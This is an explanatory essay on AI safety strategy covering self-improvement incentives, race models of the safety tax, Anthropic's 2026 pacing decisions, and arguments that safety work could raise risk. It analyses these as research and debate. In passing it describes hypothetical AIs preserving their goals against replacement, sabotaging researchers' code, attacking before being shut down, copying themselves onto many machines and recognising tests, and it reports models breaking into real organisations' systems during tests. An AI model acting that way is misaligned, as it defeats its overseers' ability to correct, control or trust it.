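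Salib (2024) replies in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. If a paperclip-making AI built a more powerful AI to collect steel, the new system might dismantle its creator for the metal.

The creator could try giving its successor the same objective, but Salib argues that this may not work, because an AI can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. Suppose that an AI rewarded for making paperclips has come to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but its creator would consider it a disaster because it doesn't bend metal. The creator also can't copy its own goal directly into the successor, because that goal is spread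 over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. An AI that retrained itself would run the same risk, since the retrained system might not share its original goals.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the result. He thinks AI will most likely learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align the result, because most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, but only a few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that followed this order would stop at roughly human ability until it had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it first.

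If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AI could improve itself without fear. Salib thinks this would also be good news, because people can already improve AI and so should soon manage the easier task of aligning it.

Salib's argument has several gaps, some of which he acknowledges. An AI might improve itself by running on faster hardware, without changing its goals much. People might keep building more powerful AI themselves, or build it with tools that have no goals to protect. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop them, for instance by putting bugs in researchers' code, but that would not be a reassuring form of safety. An AI might also build a successor despite the risk. If it expected its makers to replace it next month with a model that had different goals, it might accept even a one-in-five chance that a successor it built would share its goals.

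Another difficulty is that aligning AI with human values might be impossible even if aligning it with a simpler goal is possible. An AI that wanted only to count grains of sand could probably check a successor's goals more easily than people could check whether an AI cared about human flourishing. Impossibility would deter such an AI from building a successor only if it applied to every designer and every goal.

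The same point is a problem for some pessimists. In the familiar story, a paperclip maker improves itself a thousand times and still wants paperclips, which requires it to align each successor with its own goal. Anyone who believes that no designer can ever align a more intelligent system cannot consistently accept this story. They could still expect AIs to improve themselves recklessly and end up with goals that nobody chose, which might be just as bad for people. Or they could give up that belief and hold, as Yudkowsky does, that alignment is possible but too hard for humans at present. On that view, an AI might solve the problem before people do and use the solution to preserve its own goals.

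## Cost, rivalry and defence when a safe design exists

Suppose the impossibility arguments are wrong, and engineers find and publish a safe design for capable AI, so everyone able to build such AI knows how to build it safely. A catastrophe can still happen if somebody uses a different design, and the most obvious reason to do that is that the safe one costs more or takes longer.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes how developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A company without rivals could pay the safety tax and lose only the money, but a company with rivals may also lose customers to those that don't pay it. That company bears the whole cost of its caution, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the benefit.

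AI companies treat this as a real disadvantage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to a blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The post also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the decision to hold back a model called Mythos from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

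### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up in order to finish first. Their model has four rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, and the race ends.
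- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the model, every team can choose total safety from the start, which assumes that a safe design exists and that everyone knows about it. The design's only drawback is that it slows its builder down.

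Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team still gains overall by reducing safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

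As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where a further cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and lose it the same amount. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team still has an even chance of winning, so both are worse off than before they cut safety.

In general, n teams that know nothing about capabilities settle on a safety level of µ/(en), or on total safety if that number is above 1. The formulas for all three of the information conditions that Armstrong and colleagues consider give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

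| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Having more teams usually raises it, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak knows it is unlikely to win without cutting corners.

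When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger comes from a close race. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.5, and would prefer a nearly even chance of success to losing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, because the other team would then have to abandon safety altogether to catch up. At that level, the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

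The model also gives some support to optimists. A high µ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions, or in other words that the safety tax is low. If µ is 2 instead of 1, the two hostile teams in the first column choose total safety and the risk disappears. The size of the safety tax can therefore matter as much as whether a safe design exists.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race, a winner who takes everything and no government. An enmity of 1 is also extreme if "disaster" means that everyone dies, since a team would then be indifferent between human extinction and a competitor's success. But the teams in the model know the true risk, and a team that wrongly believed its shortcuts were harmless would take more of them.

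Later models add other factors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) mentions the gap between the leader and its competitors, and warns that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety if they are only slightly more careful than their rivals.

### How developers might spend the savings

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines whether lowering the safety tax would always make AI safer. It describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets people align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. Researchers tell every relevant company and government about it.

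Companies can use such a breakthrough to become safer or more competitive. For example, a hypothetical company with $100 million to spend might need $40 million of it to keep the chance of disaster at 5%. If the breakthrough halved that cost, the company could still spend $40 million on safety and reduce the risk, or it could leave the risk at 5% and spend the $20 million it saved on performance. If its rivals choose performance, it will be under pressure to do the same.

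*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a web app based on a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four colleagues. The announcement concludes from their model that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that people also have to think about how developers will use that research.

This problem is worst when developers can choose how much safety to buy. If a design removed all the risk, its users would have none left to hold constant, and a lower price would just attract more users. GovAI's breakthrough leaves some systems unaligned, so a company can still choose how much danger to accept.

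Lost usefulness may not be the main obstacle either. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that it is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps less than half of the explanation. A company might reject a safe design that sacrifices little usefulness because it would embarrass a senior manager or delay a launch the company has already announced.

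### Ten builders

Even if each company is very likely to adopt the safe design, at least one may not. Suppose that ten companies can build capable AI and that each has an independent 95% chance of using the safe design. The chance that all ten use it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one does not. For that chance to fall to 5%, each company would have to be about 99.5% likely to use the safe design.

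Companies' choices are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that governments require the safe design and all ten companies comply, and a 10% chance that governments don't require it, in which case each company independently has a 50% chance of using it. Each company is still 95% likely to use the design, but the chance that at least one doesn't falls from 40% to 10%. If all ten always made the same choice, it would be 5%.

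Dependence can also make a lone defector more likely. For example, the market may have room for only one company selling a faster, less safe product, so once one does, the others have no reason to copy it. If ten companies each had a 5% chance of defecting and no two would ever both defect, the chance of a defector would be 50%.

Rivalry may produce either pattern. A company that sees a competitor skip the design may feel forced to skip it too. If each company's overall chance of using the design is still 95%, this link between their decisions makes it less likely that any company skips it, but if one does, several unsafe systems will probably appear together.

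If each unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the earlier example with ten companies, then a 40% chance that somebody builds an unsafe system means a total risk of about 5%. The risk would be 65% if nobody used the safe design, so wide adoption would greatly reduce it. But someone who thinks that any unsafe superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky does, would still put the risk near 40%.

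### Pausing and pacing in 2026

Anthropic has said that what it can promise depends on its competitors. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out safeguards for models at different levels of capability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

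Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a good argument if the company that pauses is more careful than those that would overtake it, and if its pause would not influence them. But every company can believe it meets these conditions, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause, even when all would prefer a general pause.

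Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons to do with cost and evidence. It had introduced its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, by itself and at a reasonable cost, but it feared that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

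The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. By the company's own account, then, one company could achieve a modest level of safety alone, but might not be able to achieve the level needed for more dangerous systems. The safety tax may be highest for the most dangerous systems.

Amodei believes competition can also promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract employees and sometimes customers, so rival companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Safety may attract enough talent to make up for the resources it requires, a possibility that the 2013 race model leaves out. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly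 similar safety policies within months of its first one.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's standards are far too low, as he thinks they are.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

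- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to the Financial Express article *‘We must slow the pace’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too.

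Anthropic and OpenAI could each take the first step alone, but the other steps required their rivals' help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and needed government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the United States and China later agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

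Companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. In early November the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had already begun its review when Amodei made his appeal, so the finding doesn't show that he failed to act on it.

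Anthropic's most concrete step was to delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

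Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He says this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei had also proposed a law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects such a rule to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, which Lifland thinks would gain about two weeks if it continued throughout the period of fastest progress.

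Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks. Six weeks is a large part of a lead measured in months, but very little of the many years Lifland thinks people need to learn how to align superintelligence. He concludes that America can't solve the problem by slowing down on its own, because its lead over China is too short.

A voluntary delay is also hard for outsiders to check. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because the prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

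Amodei wants legislation because he thinks nothing else will make every company comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Hours after his announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its models predict text and suggested using such figures to pace the industry. In the 2013 race model, sharing such information would increase the danger. Sharing it would be much safer under an enforced agreement, because a company that discovered a close rival could not respond by cutting its precautions.

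### Whether safe systems could stop an unsafe one

If someone builds an unsafe system, safe ones might contain it. LeCun assumes this in his comparison with a spam filter, and Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Drexler, who proposed AI services as an alternative to agents, argued in 2019 that superintelligent agents with bad goals need not be able to take over a well-prepared world, because people would already have safe AI of similar ability working on their security by the time such agents appeared. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also includes the thesis that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

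Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much less hopeful. He argues that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, because attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs with enough power, and defence takes resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he describes are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans could not correct.

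The law may also favour the attacker, because a dangerous program would not obey it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI which follows its owners' instructions will have to obey the laws that bind them. It might detect a dangerous program running on a stranger's computers but have no right to break in and stop it.

On the other hand, the first misaligned systems to attack may be weak. According to the same post, a system that expects its makers to replace it within months might attack even with a small chance of success, since waiting would mean certain defeat. People would then have a warning and a chance to prepare for stronger systems.

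Drexler and Byrnes are partly describing different situations. In Drexler's scenario, people have already deployed defences when the unsafe agents arrive. Whether people would be so well prepared in reality depends first on whether safe or unsafe superintelligence arrives earlier. If an unsafe one arrives before any safe one, it may be able to stop people from ever building a defence. The safety tax makes this more likely, because a developer who skips the safe design saves time.

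A careful company that develops AI first still needs a long enough lead to prepare the world for its rivals' AI. Suppose it is eight months ahead of a careless company, and the safe design adds three months to its work. It then has five months to prepare before the careless one catches up. That might be long enough to repair the most important software, but not to replace the control systems of old power stations or build vaccine factories. If preparation takes two years, the careful company needs its rivals to wait, which is one reason slowing the whole field could help even after somebody has found a safe design.

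The balance between attack and defence also matters. If the outcome depends on total resources, nine safe systems should usually defeat one unsafe system of similar ability. They would help much less if a single successful attack, such as releasing an engineered virus, could cause a catastrophe.

Defenders don't have to stop every attempt by a misaligned AI if failed attempts can expose it. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of leading people to find the AI and shut it down, and that otherwise it tries again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. If nobody could ever find it, it would almost certainly succeed eventually. Either doubling the chance of exposure or halving each attempt's chance of success would reduce the 17% to about 9%. But exposure helps only if people can still shut the AI down, and they may not be able to once it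 has copied itself onto thousands of machines.

A defensive AI that is safe only because it can do very little, like Deep Blue, would not help against a hostile superintelligence. An AI able to hunt down dangerous systems across the world would need great power and wide freedom to act, so people would need much stronger evidence that it was safe. If it also had to be free from human correction, as in one of Byrnes's options, it would have to be benevolent, and it would be the kind of master Sparrow objects to.

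## How progress on safe design could increase the risk

A safe design that nobody uses leaves the risk unchanged. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that progress on safety can even put people in more danger.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the most general argument for this in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks a friend for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher would kill her, so the friend should refuse.

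Their argument about AI has the same form:

- A serious AI safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they prevent the failures that weaker systems would have caused.
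- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It seems to follow that people should stop making AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not help anybody build a more dangerous one.

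The chalk represents measures that postpone a failure without preventing it. A fully safe design would be more like a staircase. The argument is therefore about partial progress, which is all anyone can claim so far.

### Whether failure is certain

Cappelen and colleagues argue that making disasters rarer postpones the next one, which will then involve more powerful AI. Optimists who deny that a failure is certain therefore have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, not just that disasters will become rarer. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve that fast, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and achieving near-perfect safety takes far more precision than doing damage.

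However, imperfect safety can still be worth having. Suppose an early failure would cause 10 units of harm and a later one 100, and a safety measure prevents the early one. If the later failure is then certain, the measure raises the harm from 10 to 100. But if the later failure has only a 5% chance, its expected harm is 5, and people are better off with the measure. At a 10% chance, the expected harm is the same with or without the measure.

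The likelihood of failure remains disputed. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that *AI Survival Stories* does not substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI would engage in destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons to think success less likely.

The premise is easier to accept if a failure needs to kill only 10,000 people and can happen at any time in the next few thousand years. But terrorists using an obedient AI could also cause such a failure, so someone could be sure that one will happen without being sure that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe.

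### What happens after the first failure

The break-even figure of 10% assumes that an early failure would rule out the later one. Work may stop after an early failure, but it may also resume, and the later failure could then still happen.

Cappelen and colleagues call replies of this kind "holism", because they are based on more than the first failure. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but it is obviously right, because the later attacks will happen anyway.

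They accept this but doubt that AI is similar, since the destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. The effect of an early failure on the chance of a later one therefore matters a great deal. The table keeps the costs of 10 and 100, and its probabilities are invented:

| What an early failure would do | Chance of the later failure after an early one | Chance if the measure prevents the early one | Expected cost without the measure | Expected cost with it |
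|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the danger | 0% | 5% | 10 | 5 |
| End the danger | 0% | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Change nothing | 50% | 50% | 60 | 50 |
| Prompt better precautions | 20% | 50% | 30 | 50 |

The measure does harm overall only if it makes the later failure more likely by more than ten percentage points. That threshold would be far lower if the later failure meant extinction. If the early failure killed 10,000 people and the later one killed all eight billion, someone who counted only deaths should reject the measure if it made extinction more likely by more than 1 in 800,000. Even if disaster is not certain, an optimist therefore needs a reason to think that preventing small disasters does not make a large one more likely. They have one when the same research helps to prevent both.

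Failures might also teach people how to prevent worse ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, then by the same reasoning they make every climb worse. That holds only if one climb doesn't affect the next, but a climber who breaks her ankle may learn to bring a rope. Cappelen and colleagues also answer, more convincingly, that fallible people and organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI.

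A different kind of holist accepts the danger because AI might cure terrible diseases before anything goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative to rely on, since a powerful AI could also create diseases.

### Nets, handles and climbing down

People could also try to make failures less harmful, which undermines the premise that more powerful AI does more harm when it fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several ways to reduce risk while keeping a system useful, such as restricting access to it and containing its failures, and adds that greater capability may also strengthen safeguards.

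Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures may affect when failures happen as well as how bad they are. Even if the average date stays the same, a wider spread of possible dates can increase the expected damage. If damage equals the square of the years before the failure, a failure after exactly ten years would do 100 units of damage. A failure equally likely to come after five years or fifteen would do either 25 or 225 units, an average of 125.

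But they concede that some measures avoid the problem. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. She might then be better off even though she climbs higher.

The premise that safety measures lead to more powerful AI is also doubtful. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety a climb to armageddon* objects that the main safety measure people advocate is to pause or halt development, which the climbing example fits very badly. A halt is more like asking the climber to come down. The argument gives no reason to oppose a halt and, if anything, supports one.

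### Accidents that never happen

*AI Survival Stories* describes a more specific way safety measures could backfire. In what Cappelen and colleagues call the Crucial Scenario, somebody develops an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Since the city survives, nobody restricts AI development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned the research in time.

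They conclude that safety research has a hidden drawback, because it may lower the chance of a ban. They don't infer that people should let accidents happen, since preventing a given accident spares its victims and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using any accident or near-accident to push for a ban on dangerous research. In their reply to critics, they stress that this doesn't support causing or allowing accidents.

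The Crucial Scenario is persuasive only if the destruction of a city would have led to a lasting ban. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to one if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no simple change to the system would have prevented it. They mention that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and neither has led to a general ban.

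Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that Uber suspended testing within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Deepfake makers have shown no comparable restraint, because they are scattered and anonymous. The most powerful AI comes from a few well-known companies, so a disaster might well lead them to stop for a while, though a pause in testing is much less than a permanent worldwide ban.

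The best reply to the lost-warning argument is that people can learn from accidents that almost happen. An AI that tried to destroy a city and nearly succeeded should alarm people, and safety researchers are the most likely to notice the attempt. Other industries already collect such warnings. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US nuclear regulator requires reports of many events that could be precursors to large-scale harm, even if they did not come close to causing it. Biological laboratories have to report a spill even if nobody came close to falling ill.

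Rules for AI are less consistent. The AI Incident Database includes cases in which a system nearly caused harm, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that recent regulation tends to use narrower categories based on harm. Under such rules, when a safeguard prevents harm, the public could remain unaware that it was needed.

Accidents can also lead people to guard against the wrong danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a repository with 370 AI incidents from 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Those incidents might lead governments to restrict who can use AI, which would do little to stop a misaligned system from acting on its own.

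### Making AI worth building

Safety research may also speed up the development of dangerous AI by making AI more useful. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, writes in a passage that Cappelen and colleagues quote that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle". For example, a system that reliably does what people ask is safer in one respect and also a better product.

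In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as his main example of how progress on safety could increase the risk. Paul Christiano began developing the technique in the mid-2010s to align AI. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the technique made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. Its success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it whether or not anyone is worried about extinction.

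Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or something about as bad, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He worries mainly about the power that superintelligence would give to whoever controls it. For example, it could help a doomsday cult design a virus, which this report would call misuse. He thinks it is a mistake to treat misuse and misaligned AI as entirely separate problems, because how people approach one strongly affects the other.

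Faster development could also increase the risk from misaligned AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research, so they know less about safety when companies reach each new level of capability.

Faster progress can also reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period of rapid progress in which every month carries some chance of catastrophe. A slower pace lets researchers learn more at each level of capability, but it also exposes people to the monthly risk for longer. Delay reduces the total risk only if the first effect is larger.

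Suppose it takes 20 months to get from today's systems to superintelligence, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each month. The total risk is about 18%. Then a new alignment technique attracts so much investment that it takes only ten months. If the monthly chance stays at 1%, the total risk falls to about 10%. If the lost research time raises the monthly chance to 3%, the total rises to 26%. At a monthly chance of about 2%, the total stays at about 18%. These invented figures leave out any danger after the ten months, when people would be living with a superintelligence they had spent less time learning to align.

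Progress on safety may not last either. Cappelen and colleagues argue that researchers will keep making systems more powerful as long as the systems remain safe. A developer with a perfectly controllable system might gain a lot of power by giving up a little control, and in the long run that temptation could be overwhelming. Rivals would add to the temptation by putting the resources they saved on safety into performance.

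The argument's main weakness is that it exaggerates how much safety researchers could slow AI down by not doing alignment work. As another commenter on *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* observes, people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising alignment method. If companies would have found another way to make chatbots presentable, alignment researchers advanced the race only by the time it would have taken companies to find it.

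Some alignment work also does little to increase sales. Thornley's neutral agents, for example, would be hard to market on performance because they give up rewards rather than work to avoid shutdown.

Nielsen does not oppose alignment altogether. He compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but can be trained to the point where it slows the swimmer down. Byrnes thinks alignment would be the crucial goal if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world. Nielsen replies that the market will supply plenty of alignment research anyway. That is a good reason for a worried person to work on something else, such as governance, but it shows only that an extra alignment researcher adds little. To show that extra researchers do harm, Nielsen needs his separate claim about speed.

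### Turning good behaviour around

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better people align a model with their values, the easier it may be for someone else to align it with opposite ones. To learn what is good, a model must also learn what is bad. Once training has given it a clear distinction between the two, an adversary may be able to use that distinction to reverse the model's behaviour while leaving its other abilities intact.

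They support this with sketches of possible attacks and some earlier research, but they don't measure whether better-aligned models are generally easier to subvert. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, instead attributes language models' continued vulnerability to their ability to learn from users' instructions, which is also much of what makes them useful. If he is right, alignment does not cause the vulnerability, and a poorly aligned model with the same ability would be vulnerable too. It would still be hard to make models safe without making them much less capable.

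Even if West and Aydin are right, a well-aligned model may still be safer than a badly aligned one. A badly aligned model can be dangerous without anyone subverting it, while a well-aligned one does harm only if an adversary gets the access and skill to subvert it. Which is safer therefore depends on how many people could do that and how well the model's owners protect it.

This paradox mainly concerns misuse, since the reversed model does what the adversary wants. It would add to the risk from misaligned AI only if the adversary lost control of the result. Progress on alignment could therefore reduce the risk from misaligned AI while increasing the risk of misuse. Kirk-Giannini makes a similar distinction in response to a critic, Yum, who sees a broad conflict between reducing one risk and reducing the other. He and Goldstein had argued that building agents around language models makes a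 loss of human control less likely, and had explicitly excluded malicious users from that argument. Their conclusion could be true even if such agents greatly helped criminals.

### Evidence about the net effect

A long period without accidents would not settle whether safety work is helping. Optimists would expect such a period because they think safeguards work, while Cappelen and colleagues would expect it because they think safeguards postpone failures until AI is more powerful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly argues that a lack of incidents under a future treaty would be only weak evidence that unrestricted development was safe.

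A more informative test would be whether safeguards developed for weaker systems still work on stronger ones. If they usually do, preventing today's failures also helps prevent later ones. But if the safeguards fail with each new generation, they may mainly help developers reach the point where failures are more dangerous.

Historians could help test the lost-warning argument by comparing how governments responded to disasters and to near misses of similar seriousness. If well-publicised near misses led to restrictions almost as often as disasters did, safeguards would deprive people of few warnings. Researchers could test the alignment paradox by aligning copies of the same model to different degrees and measuring how much effort it takes to subvert each one.

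The effect of alignment research on the speed of AI development is harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the years before ChatGPT without that research. Companies' records might show how often a safety technique, rather than a gain in ability, allowed them to release a product. Researchers would also need to know how much danger the same work removed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats this as its central unknown, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

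## What the behaviour of current systems shows

Nobody has measured how much alignment research has reduced the overall risk, but people can observe how current models behave. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that could do long programming jobs alone, and were testing them for deception, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. The results are the most direct evidence available about whether people can make AI behave well and what AI does when they fail.

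### Better test results and a worse rating

Anthropic has rated the danger from its own models since 2025. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still gave a rating of "very low" to the company's most capable generally available model, and reported no new worrying signs in Opus 5. (A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's abilities and safety tests.)

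On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". The company said it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In July it had disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the rating at "low".

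Yet Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Both findings can be true, because a model can do better on a test while its makers become less confident that the test reveals what matters.

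Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument behind the rating. Part of the argument is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects them in most situations. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of them. It thinks each reason makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

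Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would not all be wrong together, but these four overlap to some extent. The good record of earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and it would have looked for it with similar tests. Anthropic says the limitations of its analysis include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale.

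Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument on behalf of METR, an outside organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

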